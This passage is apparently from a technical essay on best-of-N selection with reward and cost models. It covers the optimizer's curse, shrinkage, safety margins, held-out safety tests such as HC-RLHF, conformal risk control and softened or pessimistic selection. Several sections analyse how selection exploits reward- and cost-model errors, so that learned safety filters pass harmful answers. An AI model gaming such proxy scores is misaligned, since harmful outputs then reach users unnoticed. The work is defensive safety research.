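When weighted selection with λ = 1 chose from 100 answers, the winner's scores averaged +2.51 for reward and −2.51 for cost. For an answer with exactly those scores, shrinking each score separately halves it, which gives estimates of 1.25 for the true reward and −1.25 for the true cost. Shrinking the scores jointly gives 0.25 and −0.25, which are the true averages for such winners.

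The chance that the answer is unsafe, meaning that its true cost is above zero, changes even more. Given the cost score alone, true cost has a mean of −1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the chance is about 4%. Given both scores, the mean is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.42, so the chance is about 28%.

The 4% is correct for all answers with a cost score of −2.51 taken together, regardless of reward score. But the procedure picked this answer partly for its high reward score, and on this prompt a high reward score is evidence of hidden cost. The proof that disappointment vanishes requires a forecast based on all the information used to select the answer. Shrinking each score separately leaves the reward score out of the cost forecast, so it can correct both scores and still underestimate the harm.

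The five candidates from the opening example show how shrinking the scores affects a filter. Each percentage is the chance that an answer is unsafe.

| Candidate | Scores (r̂, ĉ) | Shrunk separately | Unsafe | Shrunk jointly | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.6, 2.0 | 1.80, 1.00 | 92% | 2.60, 2.44 | over 99% |
| B | 3.0, 0.5 | 1.50, 0.25 | 64% | 1.70, 1.45 | over 99% |
| C | 2.0, −0.2 | 1.00, −0.10 | 44% | 0.92, 0.70 | 95% |
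| D | 1.5, −2.0 | 0.75, −1.00 | 8% | −0.05, −0.40 | 17% |
| E | 0.5, −2.5 | 0.25, −1.25 | 4% | −0.75, −1.05 | 1% |

Filter-then-rank selection on the separately shrunk scores still returns C. On the jointly shrunk scores it rejects C and returns D.

### When shrinkage changes the choice

If all answers have the same prior and normally distributed errors with the same variance σ², shrinking a single reward score to its posterior mean never changes the ranking. This holds for any distribution of true rewards, because the slope of the posterior mean with respect to the score equals the variance of true reward given the score, divided by σ², which cannot be negative. The developer chooses the same answer but gets a better forecast of its true reward.

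A better forecast can be useful in itself. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes eight rounds of changes to the instructions of Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. In each round the company tested one to three new versions on real users. It excluded versions that did worse on offline safety or sycophancy checks, then adopted the one with the largest measured gain in next-day retention, if any beat the current version. Chaining the measured gains of the adopted versions gave an improvement of 29.4%, or 13.2% after shrinkage towards the average across versions.

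Retention in the company's separate product analytics rose 13.7% over the same period. Zhu and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, since the app was also changing in other ways. Their procedure was a form of filter-then-rank selection, but the reported correction covers only retention, so it can't show whether some adopted versions passed the safety checks by luck.

Joint shrinkage also leaves weighted selection unchanged in the hard case when λ = 1, because the posterior mean of r − λc is 0.1(r̂ − ĉ), which ranks answers the same way as r̂ − ĉ. At other values of λ, joint shrinkage picks different answers. The table gives averages for the answer selected from 100 candidates.

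| λ | Scores used | True reward | True cost | True r − λc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Raw | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | Jointly shrunk | 2.22 | 2.06 | 1.19 |
| 1 | Either | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Raw | −0.48 | −0.95 | 1.43 |
| 2 | Jointly shrunk | −2.06 | −2.22 | 2.38 |

At λ = 0.5, the correction makes the selected answer much more harmful. It raises the average of r − λc, as the theorem guarantees, but a developer who sets λ to 0.5 accepts two units of harm for each unit of helpfulness. On a prompt where helpfulness and harm rise together, the best answers by that standard are very helpful and very harmful. Shrinkage therefore makes a badly chosen λ more dangerous, because it raises r − λc more effectively.

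With a filter, even shrinking each score separately can change which answer is chosen, because the scores change but the threshold doesn't. Suppose true costs and cost errors both have a standard deviation of 1. If the average answer to a prompt has a true cost of +1, an answer needs a cost score of −1 or lower for its posterior mean cost to meet the threshold of zero. If the average is −1, a score of +1 or lower is enough. In the hard case the average is exactly zero, so shrinkage halves the cost scores without changing which answers pass, and 86% of the answers chosen from sets of 100 are still unsafe.

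Filtering and ranking on jointly shrunk scores lowers the failure rate to about 40%. The winner's average true cost falls from 0.71 to about −0.1, and its average true reward from 1.14 to about 0.2. The failure rate remains high because the rule limits expected cost, and the winner tends to lie just inside the limit, where the chance of being unsafe is nearly one half. To keep that chance below 5%, the developer would have to require an expected cost of −0.7 or lower, which in effect adds a safety margin.

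Shrinkage can also let a dangerous answer through. Suppose answers to a prompt have an average true cost of −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the cost model gives an unusual answer a score of +2. If the developer believes that the cost model's error on such answers has a standard deviation of 3, shrinkage keeps only a tenth of the difference between the score and the average. The expected true cost is then −0.7, so the answer passes despite a 23% chance of being unsafe. A filter using the raw score would have rejected it. Shrinking noisy costs towards a safe average is therefore incautious, unlike shrinking noisy rewards towards a modest average.

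### Objections to the prior

Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that with a very flat prior, posterior means are almost the same as the raw estimates, so using them barely reduces the disappointment. If people tend to assume that true values vary more than they really do, as the paper's author expects, part of the optimizer's curse remains.

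In the normal model with equal signal and noise, the highest-scoring of 100 answers has an average score of 3.55 and an average true reward of 1.77. A developer who assumes that true rewards have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1 sets k at 0.8 and forecasts 2.84, which removes about 40% of the gap between score and true reward. Assuming 0.5 instead gives a forecast of 0.71, which is too low by about as much as 2.84 is too high. When there is one score and the noise is equal across answers, a wrong prior changes the forecast but not which answer is chosen.

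Ben-Haim discusses an alternative that needs no prior on true values, though it still requires a scale for each error and a minimum acceptable value q. The decision maker picks the option that can tolerate the largest error, relative to its error scale, and still reach q. For an option with estimate v and error scale s, this robustness is (v − q)/s. An option with v = 3 and s = 2 loses to one with v = 2 and s = 0.5 if q is 1, but wins if q is 2.5.

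In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, Christian Smith (2019) objects more broadly that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic when uncertainty is large and poorly understood. Smith, who had worked on cost-effectiveness at the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives the example of treating people with light infections of certain intestinal worms. The case for treatment uses a series of discounts and assumptions to extrapolate from a study in a place with much heavier infections and additional types of worm. Smith doubts that anyone can do this reliably, and finds it very hard to defend any particular prior in such cases.

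A critic in the comments replied that it is just as hard to attack any particular prior, and that every method of selection has its own version of the curse. Christian Smith suggests favouring options that look good under several models. But if you choose the option that looks good under the most models, that count will also tend to overstate how good the option is. Smith does not present the suggestion as a complete solution, and the main point, that writing down a prior does not make it accurate, still stands.

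The objection is weaker for routine use of best-of-N. A developer makes the same kind of choice millions of times and can check a sample of the results, which a charity evaluator usually can't. For common types of prompt, the developer can use labelled answers to set the prior and check whether the forecasts are right. But for a new kind of dangerous request, or a style missing from the labelled sample, the developer is in much the same position as the charity evaluator.

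### When the error model is wrong

With two scores, the larger problem is the error covariance. If we use the hard case's scores again and still assume that half of each score's variance is error, every row below fits those scores equally well, but the rows give very different forecasts for an answer with scores of +2.51 and −2.51.

| Assumed error correlation | Implied true correlation | Expected true cost | Chance of being unsafe |
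|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | −0.4 | −1.76 | 0.3% |
| 0 | 0 | −1.25 | 4% |
| −0.4 | +0.4 | −0.75 | 12% |
| −0.8 | +0.8 | −0.25 | 28% |

Only trusted labels can show which row is right. With accurate labels on 100 answers, the standard error of an estimated correlation near −0.4 is about 0.08, small enough to distinguish it from 0 or −0.8. But those answers have to come from prompts where the same correlation holds, and few of them will have the very high scores that get an answer selected. A covariance fitted to ordinary answers gives little information about a dependence that appears only in the upper tail.

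Heavy-tailed errors can also make the normal formula wrong for a single score. In the earlier example, where half of all answers were worth 1 and half were worth 0, power-law errors gave an answer scoring 10 a 60% chance of being worth 1, and an answer scoring 100 only a 51% chance. The correct posterior mean falls as the score rises, so the answer scoring 10 is the better choice, even though all errors have the same distribution. The normal formula ranks the answer scoring 100 higher because it keeps a fixed share of every score.

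Mudd and colleagues modify shrinkage in the opposite direction. Their method assumes that true effects can be heavy-tailed, so it leaves extreme results nearly unchanged. For an estimate x with noise variance σ² and a prior variance τ fitted to past experiments, it keeps the share

v / (v + σ²), where v = (x² + τ)/4.

With τ and σ² both equal to 1, the results are as follows.

| Estimate | Ordinary shrinkage | Method of Mudd and colleagues |
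|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 4.33 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 9.62 |

This is sensible for an experiment on many users, where averaging makes the noise nearly normal and a very large measured effect is probably real. It would be a poor choice for a reward model whose largest scores come from its largest mistakes. Whether to believe an unusually high value depends on whether the true values or the errors have the heavier tail.

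Shrinkage can itself cause the error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* examines statistical models that use regularization, which pulls predictions towards zero where data are scarce. The resulting bias can be small on historical data but large on the decisions an optimizer selects. A cost model with this bias would understate the harm of unfamiliar dangerous answers if a score of zero, or the model's average score, counts as safe.

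The same work includes a simulation of matching refugees to cities in which no assignment could produce higher employment than random assignment. The standard method still showed gains of around 60%. Most of the statistical corrections for the winner's curse would not have helped, since they assume that the model's predictions are unbiased. The problem is widespread. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported such improvements, 53 used a predictive model to evaluate the decisions.

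Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, argue that many recent corrections only repair the estimate of the chosen policy's value, which doesn't produce a better policy if the chosen one is useless. They propose choosing the policy by trading expected improvement against the chance that the improvement will pass a significance test on separate data. In their theory, the policy with the highest expected improvement can become harder to verify as the number of people it covers grows. Posterior means, unlike the corrections they criticise, can change the choice, but only when noise or priors differ between candidates or when a threshold applies.

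### Reward models that estimate their own uncertainty

Shrinking some scores more than others requires an estimate of the noise in each, which an ordinary reward model doesn't provide. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate this noise for best-of-N. They fine-tuned a reward model by training a small set of added weights, then used the Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the trained values of those weights. Many settings of the weights fit the training data almost equally well, and the more their scores for an answer differ, the less certain its reward is. This uncertainty tends to be larger for answers unlike the training data.

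In the usual linearised form of the approximation, the average score over all these settings equals the ordinary score, so averaging alone would not change the ranking. Yang and colleagues instead subtracted a penalty that grows with the uncertainty, which they found reduced overoptimization in best-of-N. The penalty makes selection more cautious than a posterior mean would, but it lacks the guarantee of zero disappointment because the developer chooses the size of the penalty.

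A Bayesian reward model could in principle supply the error covariance as well. If one network produced both the reward and the cost score, each setting of its weights would give a pair of scores for the same answer. The covariance of those pairs would estimate how the two errors vary together for that answer, whereas the matrix E assumes the same covariance for every answer. Two separately trained models would not provide this estimate, since nothing links a weight setting of one to a weight setting of the other.

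Uncertainty about the weights covers only the mistakes that more data of the same kind would correct. If annotators ranked the light-fitting answer as helpful and marked it as safe because they missed the live wire, every setting of the weights that fits their labels would repeat both mistakes. The model would then predict a high reward and a low cost with little uncertainty about either.

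## Safety margins and checks on fresh data

With a safety margin, the filter accepts only answers whose cost score is well below the threshold. Setting the margin requires knowing only the size of the cost error, while shrinkage requires a prior and a model of how reward and cost errors vary together. A developer can also choose an answer using one set of estimates and check it using another, so that the errors that led to its selection don't also help it pass the check.

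### Why choices at the limit fail half the time

Suppose a manager wants the cheapest staffing plan that answers enough calls on time, but can only estimate how many calls each plan will answer. The best plan usually only just meets the target, because if it exceeded the target, the manager could cut staff. Lam and Qian (2019), in *Validating Optimization with Uncertain Constraints*, point out that if the manager picks the cheapest plan estimated to meet the target, that plan will actually miss it about half the time. More data reduce the size of the shortfall but not how often it happens.

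Best-of-N has the same problem on prompts where helpfulness and harm rise together, because the most helpful safe answers lie close to the threshold. Correlated errors can make it worse. In the hard case, where true reward and true cost have a correlation of +0.8 and the two models' errors have a correlation of −0.8, 86% of the answers selected from sets of 100 were unsafe.

Hong, Luo and Nelson (2015), in *Chance Constrained Selection of the Best*, note that when a constraint is tight, no procedure can be guaranteed to identify the feasible options. They therefore test each option, treating it as infeasible until the data show otherwise. The test limits how often an infeasible option passes, however small its violation, but not how often a feasible option close to the boundary fails.

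### A margin for one answer and a margin for all

Suppose cost errors are normal with mean zero and standard deviation s, and don't depend on true cost. An unsafe answer has a true cost above zero, so it can score below −z·s only if its error is below −z·s. The probability that it scores this low is at most Φ(−z). For one answer chosen in advance, a margin of 1.64s therefore limits the risk of false acceptance to 5%.

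With N answers, each unsafe one gets its own chance to pass. Adding up the chances gives

P(the filter accepts any unsafe answer) ≤ N · Φ(−z).

Keeping this below 5% for N = 100 requires Φ(−z) = 0.0005, which is a margin of 3.29s. The margin is 2.58s for 10 answers and 3.89s for 1,000. This is the Bonferroni correction. It is close to exact when the errors are independent and all the answers are exactly at the safety limit. In that case, the margin for 100 answers would be 3.28s.

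The safety margin rejects many safe answers. In this example, the true cost and the cost model's error each have a standard deviation of 1, and half of the reference model's answers are unsafe.

| Margin | Safe answers the filter rejects | Unsafe share of accepted answers | Batches of 100 with no accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | almost none |
| 1.64 (one answer) | 77% | 6% | almost none |
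| 3.29 (all 100) | 98% | 0.5% | 37% |

With the smaller margin, only 6% of accepted answers are unsafe in the hard case, but when the reward model selects the highest-ranked accepted answer from 100 candidates, the winner is unsafe about 34% of the time. With the larger margin, fewer than 1% of winners are unsafe. The bound covers every candidate at once, so it holds whichever answer the reward model ranks highest and however the reward and cost errors are correlated.

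The larger margin is also stricter than it needs to be, because it allows for all 100 answers being on the border. In this example, only about 0.5% of batches contain an unsafe answer that passes, a tenth of the allowed risk. The margin can still be too small if the developer underestimates s. If the cost error on an unfamiliar kind of answer has a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, a margin of 3.29 lets through about 14% of the answers on the border.

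A filter may have to check several kinds of harm. For 100 options and 10 constraints, an earlier rule in simulation research divided the allowed error by 1,000, the total number of checks. Hong and colleagues show that dividing it by 109 is enough. The best option has to pass all 10 of its checks, but for each of the other 99 options it is enough to rule out one error, such as passing a particular check that the option should fail. If errors are normally distributed and the allowed risk is 5%, this reduces the margin from 3.89 to 3.31 standard errors.

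### Choosing on one set of estimates and checking on another

Suppose we have a second estimate of the winner's cost, ĉ₂ = c + e₂, whose error e₂ is independent of the first set of scores and of the true values. The winner depends only on the first set of scores, so e₂ averages zero for the winner, as it does for any other answer. The optimizer's curse therefore does not affect ĉ₂, and a margin of 1.64 standard errors limits false acceptance to 5% whether the winner was chosen from 10 answers or 10,000.

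The limit applies to each check separately. If a developer responds to a failed check by trying the runner-up, and then the next answer, unsafe answers get more chances to pass. With five attempts, the risk that one passes can reach 23%.

When a check accepts 5% of unsafe answers, the share of accepted answers that are unsafe can be much higher than 5%. In the hard case with no margin, suppose the second check passes 5% of the unsafe winners and half of the safe ones. Unsafe answers then reach users on about 4% of prompts instead of 86%, but they still make up 38% of the answers that pass.

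Lam and Qian use the same idea to find a good solution in two phases. The first phase uses half of the data to produce a short list of solutions, from reckless to very cautious. The second uses the other half to estimate how often each listed solution satisfies the constraint, and returns the best one that passes with a margin. That margin has to cover only the solutions on the list, rather than every possible decision.

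They tested this on a problem with ten variables, 500 observations and 50 listed solutions. The aim was to be at least 95% confident that the chosen solution was feasible. A standard conservative formula, given the advantage of the true mean and covariance, reached an average objective of −3.57, where lower is better, and its solution was always feasible. The two-phase procedure reached −4.58 with a margin for all 50 solutions, and its solution was feasible in 99.6% of trials. With a margin for one solution, it reached −4.80 and was feasible in 98.8% of trials.

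The margin for one solution works there because the choice settles on a single solution as data accumulate. In best-of-N, extra draws add new candidates, so the choice doesn't settle.

Data kept for checking can't improve the choice. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, instead use all the data for the choice and subtract a calculated estimate of the bias. In a test with 40 assets and 100 observations, the uncorrected estimate of a portfolio's cost was too low and the estimate from five-fold cross-validation was too high, while their formula came close enough to identify the best setting. The formula requires detailed mathematical knowledge of the decision rule.

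Fresh data on a single sampled answer are hard to get, because rescoring it with the same cost model adds no information. But the developer can easily collect fresh prompts and use them to check how a model or selection rule behaves on average.

### High-confidence training with a held-out test

In 2019, Philip Thomas and colleagues built such a check into the definition of a class of learning algorithms, which they called Seldonian. The probability that a Seldonian algorithm returns a solution that breaks a stated safety limit must be at most δ. If the algorithm cannot establish that a solution is safe enough, it returns "No Solution Found".

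In their 2025 work on high-confidence safety constraints, Chittepu and colleagues apply this design to training a language model with a reward model and a cost model. Their method, HC-RLHF, has four steps:

1. Divide the prompts into a selection set and a safety-test set, which held 4,000 prompts in most of their experiments.
2. Train the language model on the selection set for high reward, subject to a deliberately pessimistic limit: the average cost score plus K standard deviations must not exceed the budget τ.
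3. Let the trained model answer the safety-test prompts, score the answers with the cost model, and calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost score.
4. Return the model if the bound is within the budget. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", after which the developer might go back to the original model.

Step 2 needs the pessimistic limit because training compares many versions of the model on the same prompts, so some versions look safe by luck. Chittepu and colleagues set

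K = 4·t_B/√B + 2·t_n/√n,

where B is the batch size, n is the size of the safety-test set, and t_B and t_n are critical values from Student's t-distribution, about 1.3 for a 10% risk. With batches of 32 and 4,000 test prompts, K is about 0.97. Training therefore aims for an average almost a full standard deviation below the budget. The final test adds only t_n/√n, or 0.02 standard deviations, because its prompts had no influence on training.

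The guarantee holds because the algorithm can return a model that exceeds the budget only if the upper bound falls below the true average cost score, which happens with probability at most δ. The pessimism in step 2 only makes the model more likely to pass, and the guarantee doesn't depend on it.

With δ = 0.1, Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials on Qwen2-1.5B, using resampled sets of 1,000 prompts. None returned a model that exceeded the budget. Even if the trials were fully independent, this result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, just under the guaranteed limit of 10%. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe model.

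They then trained Llama-3.2-3B once at each of five budgets. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF met budgets of 0, −4 and −7 but failed at −9 and −12. These results also come from the learned cost model.

As a separate check, GPT-4o-mini compared answers to 100 new prompts. On harmlessness, the Llama model trained with HC-RLHF beat the Safe RLHF version 46 times and lost 29 times, with 25 ties. The HC-RLHF version of Qwen2.5-3B won 49 times and lost 33. These results suggest a modest improvement in safety, although chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as Llama's about 6% of the time.

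### What fresh prompts leave uncorrected

The HC-RLHF guarantee, like the calibration of λ, applies to the learned cost ĉ, and the cost model has the same kinds of errors on fresh prompts. Increasing the test set from 4,000 to 40,000 prompts would reduce the allowance for sampling error from 0.02 to 0.006 standard deviations, but would not change any average underestimate of harm.

A model can also meet an average cost budget while giving some harmful answers. If 90% of its answers have a cost of −2 and the other 10% are harmful, with a cost of +5, the average is −1.3, which passes a test with a budget of zero.

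In 2026, Chittepu and colleagues published a method for calibrating λ, with a bound on how far the estimated λ will be from the best one for a given number of prompts and answers. The bound is very loose. Even if all scores lie between −1 and 1, λ is at most 1 and β is 1, the theorem requires more than nine million answers per prompt. Their experiments used 20, so the evidence that the calibration works with that many answers comes from the experiments.

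To certify true safety, the developer needs trusted labels for the answers that selection returns. If people label 299 returned answers to fresh prompts and find none unsafe, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. To compare 50 combinations of N, λ and threshold this way, the developer must divide the 5% risk among them, which raises the requirement to 688 answers per combination, all labeled safe. The multiple-comparison correction is manageable because it covers 50 procedures rather than every answer they might select.

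### A second safety model

A second cost model is cheaper than human labels, but its value depends on how far it shares the first one's mistakes. Suppose each of two safety filters misses 10% of unsafe answers, and let κ be the correlation between their misses. The share that gets past both is

0.1² + κ · 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09κ.

If the two filters' misses are independent, both filters miss 1% of cases, and the second catches 90% of what the first missed. Kohli measured an average error correlation of κ = 0.39 among nine language models on a different task. At that correlation, both filters miss 4.5% of cases, and the second catches only 55% of what the first missed. At κ = 1, the second filter catches nothing that the first missed.

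The same limit applies to the scores. When weighted selection with λ = 1 picked from 100 answers in the hard case, the winner's cost score averaged −2.51 and its true cost −0.25, an error of −2.26. Suppose a second cost model is equally noisy, and its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first model's and are related to the selection only through that correlation. It would then repeat half of the error on average, so its score for the winner would average −1.38. The average would be −0.25 if its errors were independent.

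The second cost model's errors must be unrelated to the reward model's errors as well as to the first cost model's, because selection favours answers with overestimated rewards. If a confident tone raises the reward score and lowers the second model's cost score, the second model will tend to underestimate the selected answer's cost, even if the two cost models' errors are independent.

The stage at which the developer uses the second model also matters. Suppose 12.5% of draws are unsafe and pass the first filter, as in the example with no margin, and an independent second filter misses a tenth of them. In the worst case, unsafe answers always outrank safe ones. If the developer then applies both filters to all 100 candidates before ranking, an unsafe answer passes both and wins in about 72% of batches. If the developer applies the second filter only to the winner and abstains when it fails,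 an unsafe answer gets through at most 10% of the time. This leads to more abstentions, but the second model's errors don't affect which answer wins.

### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods use labelled calibration examples to set a threshold with a guarantee that doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution. They require exchangeability, meaning that the calibration examples and the new case are equally likely to have come in any order, as when all are random draws from the same source.

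For a loss of 1 when the returned answer is unsafe and 0 otherwise, conformal risk control chooses the least strict threshold at which

(failures + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of labelled prompts and α is the allowed failure rate. With 300 prompts and α = 5%, the threshold may allow at most 14 failures. A limit of 1% needs at least 99 prompts, all without a failure.

The standard proof also requires that a stricter threshold never increases the loss, and filter-then-rank selection can violate this. Suppose that candidates C and D from the opening example, with cost scores of −0.2 and −2.0, are safe and unsafe respectively. With a threshold of zero, the procedure returns C, but with a threshold of −0.5, it rejects C and returns D. The developer could count a failure whenever any accepted answer in the batch is unsafe. This restores the condition but requires labels for all the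 accepted answers, and it is conservative in the same way as a margin for all N. The developer could also test a fixed list of thresholds and divide the risk among them.

*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) avoids the difficulty by reversing the order of selection. A helpfulness model scores the candidates, and the method keeps every candidate within a margin of the top score. If more than one remains, a "Guardian" (a safety model or a human expert) picks the safest. Conformal risk control sets the margin from a few hundred examples. Widening the margin never increases the loss, because it can only give the Guardian more candidates to choose from.

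That loss is the difference between the Guardian's score for the safest candidate overall and its score for the safest one kept. If the Guardian is a learned model, the guarantee again applies to safety as that model scores it, whereas a human Guardian would supply trusted judgements. The loss is also relative to the available candidates, so if they are all dangerous, it can be zero even though the method returns a dangerous answer.

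Other recent methods guarantee something weaker than the safety of one returned answer:

- *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) uses problems with known answers to put a lower bound on the chance that one attempt succeeds, then chooses N accordingly. If the bound is 10%, 29 draws include a correct answer with 95% probability. The proof counts best-of-N as successful if any draw is correct, so it assumes perfect selection.
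- *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) aims to return a set of sampled answers that contains at least one correct answer with a chosen probability. It depends on correctness labels. For harm, one safe answer in a set is not enough.

*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points out that such sets are of limited use when a system must give one answer or abstain. It describes methods that instead limit the error rate among accepted answers, which is closer to what a safety filter needs.

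Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, collect a different kind of label by letting annotators reject all the answers to a prompt. The reward model learns how each answer compares with rejection, so a score of zero marks the border of acceptability. Ordinary best-of-N selected unacceptable answers more than twice as often at N = 32 as at N = 1. Drawing answers in small batches and returning one only if it cleared a calibrated threshold reduced these failures by 70%. The experiment concerned the sentiment of film reviews, and an answer that an annotator accepts may still be unsafe.

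Labels collected for one stage of a system may not be enough to certify the whole system. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) notes that earlier guarantees did not establish how checking each stage separately could control the risk of the complete procedure. In the main experiment of Wachi and colleagues, the failure rate rose from 9.1% for single answers to 13.4% after ranking 256 of them, so the system would have met a 10% limit only on single answers. The calibration labels therefore have to cover the answers returned at the N the developer will use.

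The calibration examples also have to come from the prompts that users will send. A conformal limit holds only on average over prompts. If users find a prompt that reliably leads to an unsafe answer and repeat it, they break exchangeability, and their failure rate can be far above the limit.

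## Selecting less aggressively

A safety margin makes the filter stricter, and a fresh check tests the winner after selection. Developers can also weaken the ranking step so that one extreme score has less influence on which answer the user gets. Most methods for this come from work on a single reward score. Wachi and colleagues adapted one of them to selection with a safety filter.

### Drawing fewer answers

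Rare overrated answers are less likely to appear when N is smaller. In the toy problem, 14% of winners were unsafe at N = 100, but 2.3% were at N = 10. Reducing N requires no new model and uses less compute.

However, a smaller batch is less likely to contain a good answer, and Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases no N balances this risk well against the risk of exploiting model errors. The best N also varies between prompts, and a developer can rarely identify it in advance.

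Drawing fewer samples doesn't always make filter-then-rank selection safer. In the language-model experiment by Wachi and colleagues, the failure rate with the Skywork reward model was higher at N = 1 than at N = 256.

### Softened best-of-N

Softened best-of-N draws N answers as usual and then picks one at random, favouring high scores:

P(answer i) = exp(η·r̂_i) / Σ_j exp(η·r̂_j).

The sharpness η sets how strongly the choice depends on the scores. At η = 0 every answer is equally likely, and as η grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N. In the opening example, candidates C, D and E passed the filter with reward scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5. With η = 1, the rule picks them with probabilities of 55%, 33% and 12%. With η = 5, it picks C 92% of the time.

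If N grows while η stays fixed, the output approaches the reference model's distribution reweighted by exp(η·r̂). True quality then levels off, possibly at a bad level. If a group's scores are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its average weight is exp(ημ + η²σ²/2), so the spread matters more than the mean when η is large. For the toy problem, where 2.5% of accepted answers are unsafe, this gives the following limits.

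| Sharpness η | Unsafe share of returned answers as N grows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 5.0% |
| 3 | 24% |
| 4 | 83% |

The last limit takes millions of draws to reach, because it depends on unsafe answers with scores around 4.

Softening does not correct errors that are correlated between the two models. In the joint normal model, selecting on the score r̂ − λĉ changes true reward, true cost and both errors in fixed proportions, however aggressive the selection is. In the hard case with λ = 0.5, best-of-100 raised true reward by 0.95 and true cost by 0.48. A softened rule with half the effect on the combined score would raise them by about 0.48 and 0.24, so its answers would still be more harmful than the reference model's unselected answers.

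### Tuning to the peak

Khalaf and colleagues choose the strength of selection with an algorithm called HedgeTune, which needs a sample of answers with both proxy and trusted scores. The trusted scores could come from a stronger but more expensive judge. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to percentiles and searches for the selection strength at which true reward stops rising. For softened selection, this is where true reward and score percentile have zero covariance among the returned answers. If the covariance is positive, sharper selection would still help, and if it is negative, selection is already too sharp.

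Suppose true reward equals the score percentile up to the 95th and is zero above it. With best-of-N, average true reward peaks at 0.62 when N = 4 and falls to 0.07 at N = 50. With softened selection on percentiles from a very large batch, it peaks at 0.59, when η is about 4.6. A well-chosen small N can therefore do slightly better than softening.

Khalaf and colleagues also tested the method with reward models trained on preferences, a quarter of which were deliberately wrong. When the performance of ordinary best-of-N rose and then fell, tuned softened selection reached the peak and avoided the decline. The best sharpness was zero when the reward model conflicted with true reward throughout.

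The same paper proposes Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of answers (one plus a Poisson variable) and returns the highest-scoring one. It has only one parameter to tune. If scores are uniformly distributed, it is almost identical to exponential reweighting at the same average score, with a difference in KL divergence of at most 0.007.

HedgeTune assumes that true reward has at most one turning point. If true reward rises, falls and rises again, the algorithm can stop at the wrong place, but a developer can avoid this by checking a range of settings. With two scores, the choice of target matters more. In the hard case under filter-then-rank, true reward kept rising up to N = 1,000 while the share of unsafe winners rose to 96%. Tuning for helpfulness alone would therefore lead a developer to select as aggressively as possible, so the trusted scores have to measure harm too.

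### Penalizing concentration on a few answers

Huang and colleagues' method, inference-time pessimism, starts from a limit on the reward model's error on a policy's answers. The limit uses the ratio of each answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. C is the average of the squared ratio over the reference model's answers. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on those answers is ε, its average error on the policy's answers is at most √C·ε. A policy that spreads its choices widely has a small C, so it cannot depend much on rare, badly misjudged answers.

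The method therefore maximizes

E[r̂] − (β/2)(C − 1).

The penalty is β times a χ² divergence, which they define as half of C − 1. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by

w = max(0, (r̂ − ℓ)/β),

where ℓ makes the weights average one. Answers that score below ℓ never win. Above ℓ, the weight rises in a straight line with the score, much more slowly than an exponential.

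In practice, the algorithm estimates ℓ from N answers, then goes through a batch and accepts each answer with probability proportional to its weight, stopping at the first acceptance. If rewards range from 0 to R, this takes on the order of R/β draws, ignoring logarithms, while exponential weights can require about e^(R/β) draws. For R/β = 10, this is a difference between roughly 10 draws and 22,000.

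If one answer in 50 is good (C = 50) and the reward model's error ε is 0.01, the shortfall is guaranteed to be at most √C·ε, or 0.07, ignoring constants and logarithms. The corresponding limit for best-of-N with the ideal N is 0.17. Reaching 0.07 requires setting β to about ε/√C, so the developer has to know how inaccurate the reward model is and how rare good answers are. Any other fixed β gives a weaker guarantee, but that guarantee holds however many answers are drawn.

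The next table compares the method with ordinary best-of-N at N = 8,192, using answers from Phi-3-Mini. Each entry is the percentage gain in accuracy from pessimism minus the gain from best-of-N.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | +6.5 | +4.9 | +0.1 |
| GEMMA-RM | +1.5 | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| LLAMA-RM | −0.1 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| ARMO-RM | −0.7 | +4.9 | +5.0 |

Pessimism helped most with the weakest reward models, and it scored less than one point below best-of-N in the four cases where best-of-N did better. Many of the differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues picked the best β for each case but kept N at 8,192. They suggest that the gains are small because answers in these tasks are either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is nearly optimal for such tasks.

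### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* argues that the χ² penalty is too conservative because it discourages every departure from the reference model, including improvements. The paper's alternative, called caution, lowers the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar. It uses ordinary answers from the reference model to train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features. The prediction tends to be worse on unusual answers, so caution subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from the reward score.

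The predictor was trained only on GSM8K training problems. The table shows accuracy with the OASST reward model, first at the best N and then at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward score minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
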